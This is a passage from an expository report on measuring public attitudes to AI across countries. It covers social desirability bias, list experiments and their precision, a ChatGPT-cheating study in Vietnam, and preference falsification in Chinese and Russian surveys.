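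Removing the interviewer reduces misreporting, but the measured effects can be small. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections. Researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview and could check official records to see whether they had voted. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. Most people probably feel more pressure to say that they voted than to say that AI excites them.

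A wish to please an interviewer also cannot explain why Ipsos found much more excitement in Indonesia than Pew did, because Pew's respondents faced an interviewer, while most of Ipsos's answered alone. An audience effect would have to come from another source, such as respondents' ideas about who runs the panel and what those people want to hear.

### Students who say that other students use AI

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), by researchers at the University of Chicago, is the best-known evidence that people misreport their use of AI. Its starting point is that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. In the winter of 2024–25, the researchers asked 338 undergraduates about their own use of AI and that of their peers. This method, called indirect questioning, is based on the idea that people who won't admit to something themselves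 will readily attribute it to others.

About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. According to Imas's interview with Chicago Booth Review, students most often said they used it zero to one day a week, while their median answer for others was four to five days. Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90%. If he is right, about one in three users denied using AI, even though the survey was anonymous.

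To find out why the answers differed, the researchers showed the result to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that they mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, adds that one student mentioned the risk of expulsion. *Underreporting of AI use* concludes from such answers that social desirability bias is a key driver of the gap.

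The 98 students gave theories about why other people might misreport, and no one checked those theories against what students did. One student offered the opposite explanation, that a small group relies on AI for coursework and leads others to think that most people do. The Hechinger Report compares this with public health research on alcohol, drugs and casual sex, where students often overestimate what their peers do. A chatbot open on a laptop in a lecture is easier to notice than a student working without one.

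The wording of the question about peers may explain much of the gap, even if no student misjudged their peers. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student on campus uses AI, and Imas describes asking about "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it, and every well-informed student should say so. Honest answers could therefore produce 60% on the question about oneself and up to 100% on the question about the average student. Alex Kale, one of the study's authors, expects the two figures to estimate the same quantity, but they would do so only if the students had estimated the percentage of their peers who use AI.

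This objection is weaker against the answers about frequency. Students most often report using AI zero or one day a week themselves, but describe the typical student as using it four or five days a week. These answers are hard to reconcile unless students understate their own use, overstate that of others, or both.

*Generative AI in Higher Education: Evidence from a Liberal Arts College* (2025) reports on a survey at another American college that asked about percentages and found hardly any gap between students' own use of AI and their estimates of their peers' use. On average, students estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% said that they used it at least occasionally themselves. The comparison is not exact, because the question about peers covered only schoolwork and the question about students' own use covered any purpose. Students in groups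 with higher use also gave higher estimates for their peers, which suggests that they were judging by the people around them.

*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their use of AI from classmates and instructors, a pattern it describes as "Shame and Guilt as Social Regulators". Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. Eight of the 19 were comfortable telling close friends, or people who already used AI openly. This fits the theory well, since the same person hid the same behaviour from one audience and disclosed it to another. It does not show how such a student would answer an anonymous survey, and these students were evidently willing to tell the interviewers.

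Pollsters should therefore not add 30 points to self-reported AI use, in Chicago or anywhere else. Imas acknowledges that comparing students' answers with records of what they did on their computers would show how many deny using AI. The Chicago result is good evidence that AI use is an awkward subject on campus, but until someone makes that comparison, the size of the error remains uncertain.

The awkwardness may also be fading. Imas expects the shame to last only a short or medium time, until colleges settle how students may use AI. In a spring 2026 survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher, described in the blog post *Research paper* (2026), 84% of students reported using generative AI at least once a week, far above the 60% in Chicago just over a year earlier. The surveys asked different questions, probably at different universities, and real use has surely grown. But if students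 have also become more willing to admit using AI, part of the rise is a change in bias, and the rule that bias cancels out of a trend within one country does not hold.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets respondents express a view without revealing it. The pollster randomly splits the sample into a control group, which sees a list of ordinary statements, and a treatment group, which sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.

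Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people really believe AI will do their country more good than harm, but suspects that some say so because the government promotes AI. The control list might contain four statements: "I follow sport", "I trust the weather forecast", "I would like to live abroad" and "Petrol is too cheap". The treatment list adds the statement about AI. With 500 people in each group, the answers might look like this.

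| Number of statements agreed with | Control group (4 statements) | Treatment group (5 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 150 | 110 |
| 2 | 175 | 165 |
| 3 | 100 | 130 |
| 4 | 25 | 55 |
| 5 | – | 10 |
| Mean | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Because the pollster assigned people at random, the two groups should agree with the ordinary statements equally often, apart from sampling error. The extra 0.40 in the treatment group must come from the statement about AI:

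**share holding the view = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group**

Suppose the list experiment estimates that 40% of people believe AI will do more good than harm. If the pollster then asks the control group directly and 55% say so, the estimated bias is 15 points. Only the control group should get the direct question, because the treatment group has already seen the statement and may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

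The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that there is no design effect, meaning that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the ordinary ones. If the statement about the country's future makes 5% of the treatment group feel patriotic enough to drop "I would like to live abroad" from their count, the estimate falls from 40% to 35%.

The other assumption, which survey researchers call "no liars", is that people count the sensitive statement honestly. It is most likely to fail when the honest answer is the lowest or highest possible count, because that count reveals the respondent's view. Someone in the treatment group who answers "none" reveals that they do not think AI will do more good than harm. In the example, 30 people should answer "none". If they all say "one" to hide their view, this floor effect raises the mean by 30 ÷ 500, or 0.06, and the estimate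 rises to 46%.

When a statement is embarrassing, such as "I have used AI to cheat", answering "all of them" reveals that the respondent agrees with it. Ten people in the table gave that answer. If they had all said "four" instead, this ceiling effect would have lowered the estimate from 40% to 38%. Pollsters protect against both ceiling and floor effects by choosing ordinary statements that rarely all attract the same answer, for example one that nearly everyone agrees with and one that nearly everyone rejects. The floor effect matters more when measuring enthusiasm about AI in a country that promotes it.

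Careless answers cause a different kind of error. Suppose a fifth of respondents pick a number at random from the range on offer. They will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, which adds 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5) to the difference between the groups. A view that nobody holds would then appear to have 10% support. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, so if one country's panel has more careless members than another's, the list experiment will introduce its own differential bias.

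Researchers can test for this with a placebo, a statement that nobody should agree with. Any difference between the groups is then an error. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) did this in list experiments on AI models, and adding "The Sun rises in the West" to the list left the models' average counts unchanged. In a survey of people, the pollster could put such a statement on the control list so that both lists have five statements. The careless fifth would then have the same average count in both groups, so the estimate would be a fifth too low, whatever the true figure, instead of being pulled towards 50%.

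### What the method costs in precision

Hiding each person's answer also hides it from the pollster. The standard error of a list estimate is

√( s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀ )

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the counts in the treatment and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. Standard deviations of about 1 are typical. With 500 people in each group the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063, which is about 6 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

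Blair and colleagues make a similar comparison for 2,000 people. Using the average spread of counts in past studies, they find a standard error of 4.09 points for the list experiment and 1.10 for the direct question, so the variance of the list estimate is about 14 times as large. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000. Whether it is still worth using depends on how much bias it removes. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata* to the article, the list estimate is likely to be closer to the truth only if the bias in the direct question exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

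Comparisons between two countries are even less precise. To find out whether people in country A exaggerate more than people in country B, a pollster has to run a list experiment in each and subtract one measured bias from the other. If each list estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 6.3, or about 9 points, even before adding the smaller errors in the direct questions. A measured difference in bias below about 18 points therefore cannot be distinguished from zero at the 95% level. The true difference would have to be about 25 points for the pollster to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

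A 10-point difference in bias is enough to reorder many countries in the AI rankings. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take more than 6,000 people in each country, six times the usual national sample. Across 30 countries, that is nearly 190,000 interviews to test a single statement.

Some designs need fewer respondents. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different ordinary statements, and the sensitive statement appears on one of them at random. This halves the variance, so about half as many people are enough. Choosing ordinary statements that are negatively correlated cuts the variance by 40 to 55%. In a study of an anti-abortion ballot measure, using the official vote count reduced it by 88%, but no such count exists for opinions about AI.

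### Thirty years of results

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not, for a total of 487 in 154 papers. For 264 of these, they had both a list estimate and a direct one, along with a prediction from the researchers that people would over-report or under-report. The table shows the average difference between the direct answer and the list estimate. A positive number means more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly.

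| Subject | Expected error | Studies | Average difference (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Under-reporting | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | Over-reporting | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Under-reporting | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |
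| Criticism of authoritarian governments | Under-reporting | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Support for authoritarian governments | Over-reporting | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| All subjects | Under-reporting | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 |
| All subjects | Over-reporting | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 |

Most of the averages are below 10 points, and the prejudice studies found almost nothing, which surprised Blair and colleagues. The largest average is for support for authoritarian governments, where respondents may fear punishment as well as disapproval. Those 21 studies make up nearly a third of the 68 in the final row, so the 12-point average for over-reporting should not be applied to subjects where people have nothing to fear.

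The bias varies a good deal between settings. Blair and colleagues estimate that the over-reporting of voting would lie between 0 and 13 points in half of all settings, and far outside that range in some. They caution that, because list experiments are imprecise, their data can rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most subjects but not smaller biases. They judge that 98 of the 264 studies were too small to be likely to improve on a direct question, and that only 59 were large enough both to estimate the true share and to demonstrate a bias reliably.

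The difference between a list estimate and a direct answer measures bias only if the list estimate is accurate. Of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could test for design effects, 160 passed, although researchers whose lists fail may not publish them. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for studies with a stricter check, in which researchers know what each respondent actually did. They found only two that tested list experiments, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question.

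One of the two concerned tax evasion by Ugandan firms. When asked directly, 85% of the evaders denied it. But the list experiment wrongly counted about 18% of non-evaders as evaders, compared with 5% for the direct question, and the researchers blamed misunderstanding of the task. In the other, which concerned voting, some respondents gave a reasonable-looking number without working through the list. These are the careless answers described above, so a higher figure from a list experiment does not necessarily mean that respondents answered more honestly.

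Other ways of protecting respondents have problems too. In the randomised response technique, people flip a coin in private and answer truthfully on heads but say "yes" on tails, so that no single "yes" reveals anything. Bursztyn and colleagues report that it raises admissions of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average, but that its accuracy varied enormously where researchers could check the answers. In one study fewer than 23% of people trusted it to keep them anonymous, though more than 79% said they understood the instructions. Elaborate promises of secrecy can also alert people that a question is sensitive. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that researchers first work out why people would misreport, then choose a method that addresses that motive. A list experiment can help when people fear the interviewer's opinion or a penalty, but not when they want to keep a good opinion of themselves.

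### Cheating with ChatGPT in Vietnam

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) report a list experiment on AI use, conducted in May 2023 with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. The students had reason to misreport their use, because their schools had warned them that cheating with AI could mean failing a course or, for a repeated offence, expulsion, and the survey invitation came through the schools' internal systems.

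The control group received four statements about student life, such as having earned a top mark or planning to take a master's degree. One treatment group also received a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT, and another received one about intending to do so. The control group then answered direct questions about past and intended cheating with ChatGPT.

| | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference |
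|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (standard error 6.8) | 14.0 points (standard error 7.0) |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% (standard error 6.9) | −0.9 points (standard error 7.2) |

Nguyen and Goto conclude that cheating was almost three times as common as students admitted. Their data are also consistent with much smaller or larger ratios, since the 95% range for the list estimate runs from about 10% to 37%. The 14-point difference between the list estimate and the direct answer is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and school, the list estimate fell to 20.4%, about 11 points above the direct answer, and the 95% range for that difference includes zero.

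The result for intentions is harder to explain by shame. More than a fifth of the students said openly that they planned to cheat, more than twice as many as admitted having done so. A university can punish past cheating but can hardly punish a plan, so students may have been worried about the penalty. Another possible explanation is that some students hadn't got round to using ChatGPT, which was only six months old. The word "cheat" is also open to interpretation, since a student who asked ChatGPT to tidy up an essay may not think it applies.

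The experiment passed the usual checks. A test found no design effect, and fewer than 9% of any group gave either extreme answer. A ceiling effect could not have hidden much cheating. About 5% of the control group agreed with all four statements, so at most about that share of the treatment group had to choose between admitting to cheating by answering "five" and understating their count. Two percent of the treatment group answered "five".

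List experiments quickly become imprecise when the sample is split into groups, as the breakdown by type of student shows. Among women in their first two years, the estimated share who had cheated was −10%, with a standard error of about 13 points. A share cannot be negative, so this figure is noise or a sign that an assumption failed for that group. Nguyen and Goto report it as no evidence of cheating. They compare it with their estimate of 33% for women in later years, which has a standard error of about 16 points, and recommend stricter management of those students in their final years. A university would be unwise to single out a group of students on that evidence.

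### No list experiment on AI policy across countries

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a multi-country list experiment on attitudes to AI policy. Nguyen and Goto studied behaviour at one university, and Chupilkin's respondents were AI models. Researchers have run multi-country list experiments on other subjects, including attitudes to minorities, so cost and priorities probably explain the gap. As a result, none of the international AI rankings has a measured correction for social desirability bias.

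A pollster with an ordinary budget could learn more by letting some respondents answer privately than by running a list experiment. In a face-to-face survey, interviewers could give a random half of respondents a tablet or paper ballot to fill in unseen, and question the other half aloud. Blair and colleagues point out that methods of this kind reduce bias without losing precision. With 500 people in each half and shares near 50%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 3 points, and comparing that difference across two countries has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The smallest difference in bias the pollster could detect between the countries would be about 9 points, half of what a list experiment of the same size requires. Private answering hides responses only from the interviewer and anyone in earshot, so a respondent who thinks the government will read the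 completed forms has as much reason to be careful as before.

Until someone runs such a test, any allowance for social desirability in AI attitudes has to be based on studies of other subjects. Where people do not fear punishment, the closest comparisons are the studies of prejudice, which found average effects between −1 and +4 points, and the studies of voting, which found +7. Opinions about AI seem nearer to the low end. Few people in a country with divided opinion can guess whether a stranger on the telephone wants to hear that they are excited or worried, and liking AI is not a civic duty as voting is. An error of 3 or 4 points in each country, in an unknown direction, seems a fair guess. When two countries are compared, their errors combine to about 5 points, which is smaller than the allowance for translation and would matter only for countries close together in a ranking.

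Self-reported use of AI at school or work needs a wider margin for misreporting. The only estimate from a list experiment, 14 points in Vietnam, concerns cheating, which is more serious to admit than using a chatbot. Even so, two countries that differ by 10 points in self-reported use among students or employees could easily have the same true rate, or the opposite order, if one country's schools punish AI use and the other's employers reward it.

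## Fear of the state and preference falsification

People may give false answers to a survey if they think the government can read their answers and fear punishment for their real opinions. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. The term also covers lies that people tell for fear of neighbours or colleagues, but fear of the state matters most for international rankings, because governments differ widely in which opinions they punish.

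### Kuran's theory

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran separates what people privately want from what they say they want. One person's statement hardly changes what a government does, so people mainly weigh the consequences for themselves. They falsify when

**punishment avoided + reward gained > discomfort of stating a false opinion**

The punishment depends on how many others speak up, because a government can punish one critic more easily than a million. In an example adapted from Kuran, ten people all dislike their government. One would criticise it alone, two would do so once two others had, the next six would need three, four and so on up to eight others, and the last never would. Only one person speaks. If one of the two who need two others comes to need only one, she joins the first critic, the other person who needs two then joins, and each new critic brings in the next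 until nine people have spoken. Polls before and after would show opposition rising from 10% to 90%, although nobody's opinion of the government had changed.

If people suddenly become more or less afraid of the state, the bias in their survey answers changes too, so it does not cancel out of a trend. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point to China's pandemic lockdowns, which most people obeyed until protests against them broke out in several large cities. A survey from a few months earlier might not have given any sign that protests were coming.

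Falsification and the wish to look good also need different remedies. Moving a survey online removes the interviewer whom people want to impress, but may worry people who think the state monitors the internet. Fear also pushes everyone towards the same answer, so individual errors do not cancel out. The two motives can be hard to tell apart, especially when people are hiding their views from the public. *Reputational Self-Censorship* describes Chinese internet users who hold back their views to avoid sanctions from fellow citizens, not officials.

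### Which questions about AI are political

Survey respondents have a reason to hide their views on AI when an honest answer could count as criticism of the state. Someone who disagrees that AI products make them excited is criticising a phone assistant or a shopping app. The question carries some risk in China, where the government has made leadership in AI a national goal, but few people would expect trouble for saying that AI products don't excite them.

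Asking people whether they trust the government to regulate AI is different, because answering "no" means admitting distrust of the government. Many respondents probably treat it as a question about the government itself, as many Indians in Pew's survey seem to have done. Questions about support for state surveillance may be the most sensitive. Respondents may worry that the government running the cameras will see their answers, and that objecting will make them look as if they have something to hide.

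*In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people in different countries skip survey questions about their government. People in many authoritarian countries skip them no more often than people in democracies do. The rates are higher in countries where no one can compete for the top office in an election. Skipping is a rough indicator of fear, since a frightened person can tick "strongly agree" instead. The comparison still suggests that fear varies among authoritarian countries, so a forecaster should not apply one correction to every country with a low democracy score.

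### List experiments in China

China is the best-studied case, and several teams have compared direct answers there with list experiments. Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a national sample face to face, and found almost no falsification. Robinson and Tannenberg ran four online for *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) and found much more.

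Two later projects asked about several political subjects. In spring 2018, just after China removed the limit on presidential terms, political scientists surveyed 1,602 internet users about the central government, local government and that change. In June and November 2020, another team surveyed about 2,000 people each time, with quotas to match the census on age, sex, income and province. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

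| Survey | Subject | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13, face to face | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg, online | Four common measures of support for the regime | – | – | 16 to 22 |
| Spring 2018, online | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Spring 2018, online | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
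| Spring 2018, online | Removing the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| 2020, online | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65 to 70% | 25 to 30 |
| 2020, online | The government works for the people | 91 to 94% | about 65% | 26 to 29 |
| 2020, online | China's system of government is the best | 86 to 89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

The 2018 figures on term limits leave out people who chose a neutral answer to the direct question. The 2020 surveys also asked people who would not join a protest why not. Only 8% said they were afraid, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

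Falsification can reverse a comparison between groups as well as inflate overall support. In June 2020, members of ethnic minorities were about 5 points more likely than the Han majority to tell the pollster directly that they supported Xi. In the list experiment, they were about 20 points less likely to support him. The state represses minorities more, so they have more reason to hide their views. A ranking of countries could reverse in the same way.

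### Why the estimates disagree

Tang's method may partly explain his low figure. He used face-to-face interviews, and interviewers in China report that some people count the items on their fingers, which shows how many they agree with and sometimes which ones. Some of his harmless statements, such as one about attending a match every week, were also easy for an outsider to check. The 2020 team used vaguer ones, such as "I would consider myself a sports fan". If people did not believe that the list protected them, they had little reason to answer it more honestly than the direct question.

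Real change could also explain some of the difference, since China's government tightened its control of public speech between 2012 and 2020. Differences between the samples could too, because Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and an online sample contains many of them. In the 2018 survey, people on high incomes also overstated their trust, while those on low incomes did not. One possible reason is that people need to know which opinions are risky before they can hide them. In a Kazakh experiment in *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a reminder of surveillance raised self-censorship by only 0.9 points among people who did not use international media, and by about 5 points more among those who did.

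Much of the disagreement may be noise. In the 2018 survey, the list estimate for local government was 67%, and its 95% range reached below 50%, so the margin was at least 17 points. The gaps of 5, 14 and 23 points mostly fit the idea that people lie more as a question gets closer to the top leadership, but with margins that wide, the same data would also fit three equal gaps.

More awkwardly, list experiments may produce a gap even when nobody is afraid. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Russia using lists of politicians. The placebos were figures whom Russians have no reason to fear praising or criticising, such as Fidel Castro.

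| Person | Date | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 79 to 81% |
| Fidel Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Vladimir Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40 to 44% |
| Fidel Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Alexei Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Vladimir Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Fidel Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

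In March 2021, list experiments put support for both Putin and Castro roughly a third lower than direct questions did, and in June 2022 about a quarter lower. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. They judge it more likely that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested than that Russians were equally afraid to be honest about Castro. Estimated support for Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just jailed, was no lower in the list experiment. Since the lists probably undercounted his supporters too, some of them may have hidden their support when asked directly.

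If the Chinese lists also missed a third of true support, 95% support for Xi would show up as 63%, slightly below what the 2020 team found. The one-third figure comes from Russia, where the interviews were face to face, so it may not apply to China. But the 2020 lists used statements instead of names, and when Frye and colleagues tried lists of statements, the shortfall for Castro rose to 31 points.

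The 2020 team ran a related check by asking about hiking, travel and city life directly and then again in a list. About half of respondents gave a count that did not match their earlier answers. If half of a sample picked numbers at random, true support of 94% would appear as 72%. But the estimates barely moved when the researchers removed everyone who had failed the check. They should have risen if careless counting were the main cause of the gap. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects fear, but nobody can say how much without placebo lists in China.

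### What a surviving majority shows

Every list estimate of trust in the central government or support for Xi in these surveys is above 50%, so fear alone does not explain China's high approval ratings. The 2020 team treats its figures as an upper limit, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the list either. Frye and colleagues' results suggest that the same figures could be too low. The Chinese data do not show which error is larger.

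Majority trust in a government does not imply majority support for each of its policies. In 2018, most respondents trusted the central government, but a list experiment did not find majority support in the same sample for removing the term limit. A ministry that cites general trust as evidence of public backing for a particular AI system would overlook this difference.

A sincere opinion may depend on what people are allowed to know. Someone who has only read that cameras catch thieves can honestly support them, then change her mind when she learns that they also record who attends a meeting. However well a pollster protects respondents' privacy, their answers cannot show what they would think after an open debate.

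### Cameras, censors and Xiao Zhang

Guo and Kostka tested that kind of change directly. In June and July 2023, they gave 4,507 people in mainland China randomly assigned versions of a short story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In one version, the authorities record Xiao Zhang's payments, journeys and private chats. In another, street cameras film everyone. Others describe posts that vanish or websites that become unavailable, or combine surveillance and censorship. A control group read a version that mentions neither.

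The respondents then rated how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place. They also said how far they understood, accepted, supported and were satisfied with both the digital controls in the story and the government's digital practices in real life. Stories about control made people less happy and, in most versions, less secure. Anger and other negative feelings rose less. Personal surveillance had the strongest effect on attitudes. Averaged over the versions, it lowered the attitude index by 0.53 for the controls in the story but by only 0.24 for the government's real practices.

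The two sets of questions measure relative falsification. If people feel freer to criticise a fictional situation than the real one, the difference between their answers shows some of what they are holding back. On average, attitudes to real life were 4.9% more positive. This figure cannot be compared with the percentage-point gaps in the list experiments, because it is a difference in average ratings, not in the share of people who hold a view.

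Guo and Kostka suggest self-censorship as one cause and rationalisation as another, since people who have to live with surveillance may persuade themselves that it targets others. A simpler explanation also fits. Most of the stories describe a person who discovers something unpleasant, so a respondent who has made no such discovery could honestly rate her own situation higher. The 4.9% could therefore overstate how much more cautious people are when answering about their own lives. But cautious people may soften their answers about the story too, so the figure is a poor measure of total falsification.

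The interviews that accompanied the survey contain plenty of criticism. One person was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitors private conversations, and another had felt choked when unable to post something. Interviewees worried much less about street cameras, and one argued that only criminals would mind them. Their answers do not sound like recited slogans, though people willing to discuss such things with a researcher may be bolder than average.

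### Chinese doubts about facial recognition

*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) compared opinions of government-led technology in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online surveys that recruited people through apps and mobile websites. In 2019, 9% of Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition, compared with 32% in Germany, 26% in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom. In 2018, only 2% of Chinese respondents opposed the social credit systems, which reward and punish people or firms for their conduct. In 2020, 2% of Chinese respondents opposed contact-tracing apps, compared with 27% in Germany.

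The difference between 9% and 2% suggests that Chinese respondents do not simply approve of whatever the state promotes. They were more critical of facial recognition than of a vague scheme or an app that promised protection from a virus. The surveys took place in different years with different samples, though, so some of the difference may come from timing.

Kostka suspected that some Chinese doubters hide behind the neutral option, which 25% chose on facial recognition. If all of them were really opponents, Chinese opposition would be 34%, about the same as in Germany. If none were, the gap with Germany would be 23 points. The 2018 survey offers a clue to where the truth lies. Among people who gave a neutral answer on the presidential term limit, the list experiment put support for removing it at 44%, which leaves 56% who did not support it. Applying that share to facial recognition gives

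9 + 0.56 × 25 = 23% opposed,

the same as in the United Kingdom. The calculation probably goes too far. A list has no neutral option, so people who truly have no opinion must either count the statement or not, and would split roughly in half. A figure of 56% is therefore weak evidence that neutral people were hiding anything. Opponents who claimed to be in favour would raise the true figure, but the data contain no trace of them.

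Chinese pollsters have also published unfavourable results. In 2019 the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre, part of the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, asked 6,152 people about facial recognition. About 74% wanted the option of proving their identity in another way, and data leaks were the most common worry. Wanting a choice is milder than opposing the technology, and many users were probably thinking of companies when they worried about leaks. The poll still shows that a large majority of respondents in China can criticise how an AI system works, and that a newspaper's research centre can publish the result.

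People have also complained outside surveys. Kostka describes lawsuits against companies that collected facial data improperly, and the city of Suzhou's 2020 plan to score residents' behaviour with a "civility code". Suzhou dropped the code within days of a public outcry. These complaints targeted firms and a city government, which are safer to criticise than the national leadership. That matches the small gap for local government in the 2018 list experiment. Criticising AI products in a survey therefore seems safer than criticising surveillance by the central state.

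### Democracy and acceptance of AI

If people in undemocratic countries generally overstate their enthusiasm for AI, reported enthusiasm should be higher where democracy is weaker. Kiss and Rosa-García (*Democracy and AI Acceptance*, 2025) found that pattern in the Melbourne study's data from 47 countries. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the average answer falls for each additional point on the index.

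| | No other factors included | With income, age, sex, education and AI literacy included |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | 0.133 | 0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | 0.173 | 0.068 |
| Trust in AI | 0.179 | 0.044 (not statistically significant) |

On its own, the democracy score accounts for about half of the variation between countries in each of these attitudes. The pattern also appears with two other measures of democracy and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque or top-down decisions may mind opaque AI less, or may come to defend the institutions they live under. They do not discuss preference falsification as an explanation.

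Falsification should be concentrated in countries where criticism is dangerous, so if fear there produced the pattern, excluding them should weaken it. When Kiss and Rosa-García repeated the analysis without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the slope for acceptance instead steepened from 0.133 to 0.168, and the slopes for the other two attitudes also steepened. On average, the four countries must therefore report less enthusiasm than the trend in the other 43 predicts for countries with so little democracy. This does not rule out falsification in China, because the trend may not be linear at the bottom of the index and the rating scale limits how much enthusiasm people can report. But falsification is unlikely to be the main cause of the overall pattern, because the pattern persists without the four countries and most of the other 43 hold competitive elections.

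A survey of eight European countries by Pham and others (2025) also suggests that the difference in attitudes is real. Kiss and Rosa-García report that people in the flawed democracies had a more positive overall attitude to AI than people in the full democracies, although they did not trust AI applications more. Few people in any of these countries would fear punishment for disliking AI.

Other national differences explain more than either fear or democracy. Adjusting for income, age, sex, education and AI literacy cuts the three slopes by 61–75%. Poorer countries tend to be less democratic and younger, and their online panels are more skewed towards keen internet users. Acquiescence may also contribute. Two of the three AI literacy measures are self-ratings of knowledge and skill, and a national habit of giving high ratings would raise these along with trust in AI. Adjusting for them therefore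 removes some of that habit from the comparison, and perhaps some real differences in attitude.

The remaining link between democracy and acceptance is small, and its size is uncertain. The full model has 11 explanatory factors for 47 countries, which leaves little information to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations. The study supports a modest real difference in acceptance between more and less democratic countries, but it does not justify discounting the enthusiasm reported in every undemocratic country.

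### How much carries over to AI

The argument for a large correction rests on Chinese list experiments, which mostly show gaps of 14 to 30 points on national politics. The Chinese government treats AI as a national project. Online respondents cannot be sure whether officials will treat a complaint about an app as a complaint about policy, so the safest course is to be positive about everything. Robinson and Tannenberg also warn that comparisons between countries are misleading when people falsify their answers more under one type of regime than another.

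However, these gaps come from questions about the regime itself. The gap for local government, which people can criticise more safely, was only 5 points. Placebo lists in Russia also show gaps similar in size to those for the regime, even though fear is not a factor. Chinese respondents do criticise facial recognition, and 40% told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous, an answer that state propaganda would be unlikely to encourage.

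The size of this error, like that of misreported AI use, depends on how many people could misreport, so a better quantity to carry over than the gap is the share s of people with the unwelcome view who claim the approved one. If t is the true share and r the reported one,

r = t + s(1 − t), so t = (r − s) / (1 − s)

In the 2018 survey, for example, 33% did not trust local government according to the list experiment, and reported trust was 5.3 points too high, so s was 5.3 ÷ 33, or 16%. The table applies this rate and two others to the 83% of Chinese respondents who told Ipsos that AI products excite them, and leaves the American figure of 33% uncorrected.

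| Rate of falsification taken from | s | Corrected Chinese excitement | Lead over the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| No falsification | 0% | 83% | 50 points |
| Trust in local government | 16% | 80% | 47 points |
| Removing the presidential term limit | 36% | 73% | 40 points |
| Trust in the central government | 59% | 59% | 26 points |

China would stay well ahead even if its respondents lied about chatbots as often as they seem to lie about the central government, which is implausible. For the lead to vanish, three quarters of the Chinese respondents who were not excited would have to claim that they were. The rate for local government seems the most reasonable of the three for a question about products, and the rate for term limits is a cautious upper bound. Together, these two rates imply a correction of roughly 3 to 10 points. Some of it may duplicate the correction for acquiescence,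 because people who tick "agree" out of habit give the same answer as those who do so out of fear.

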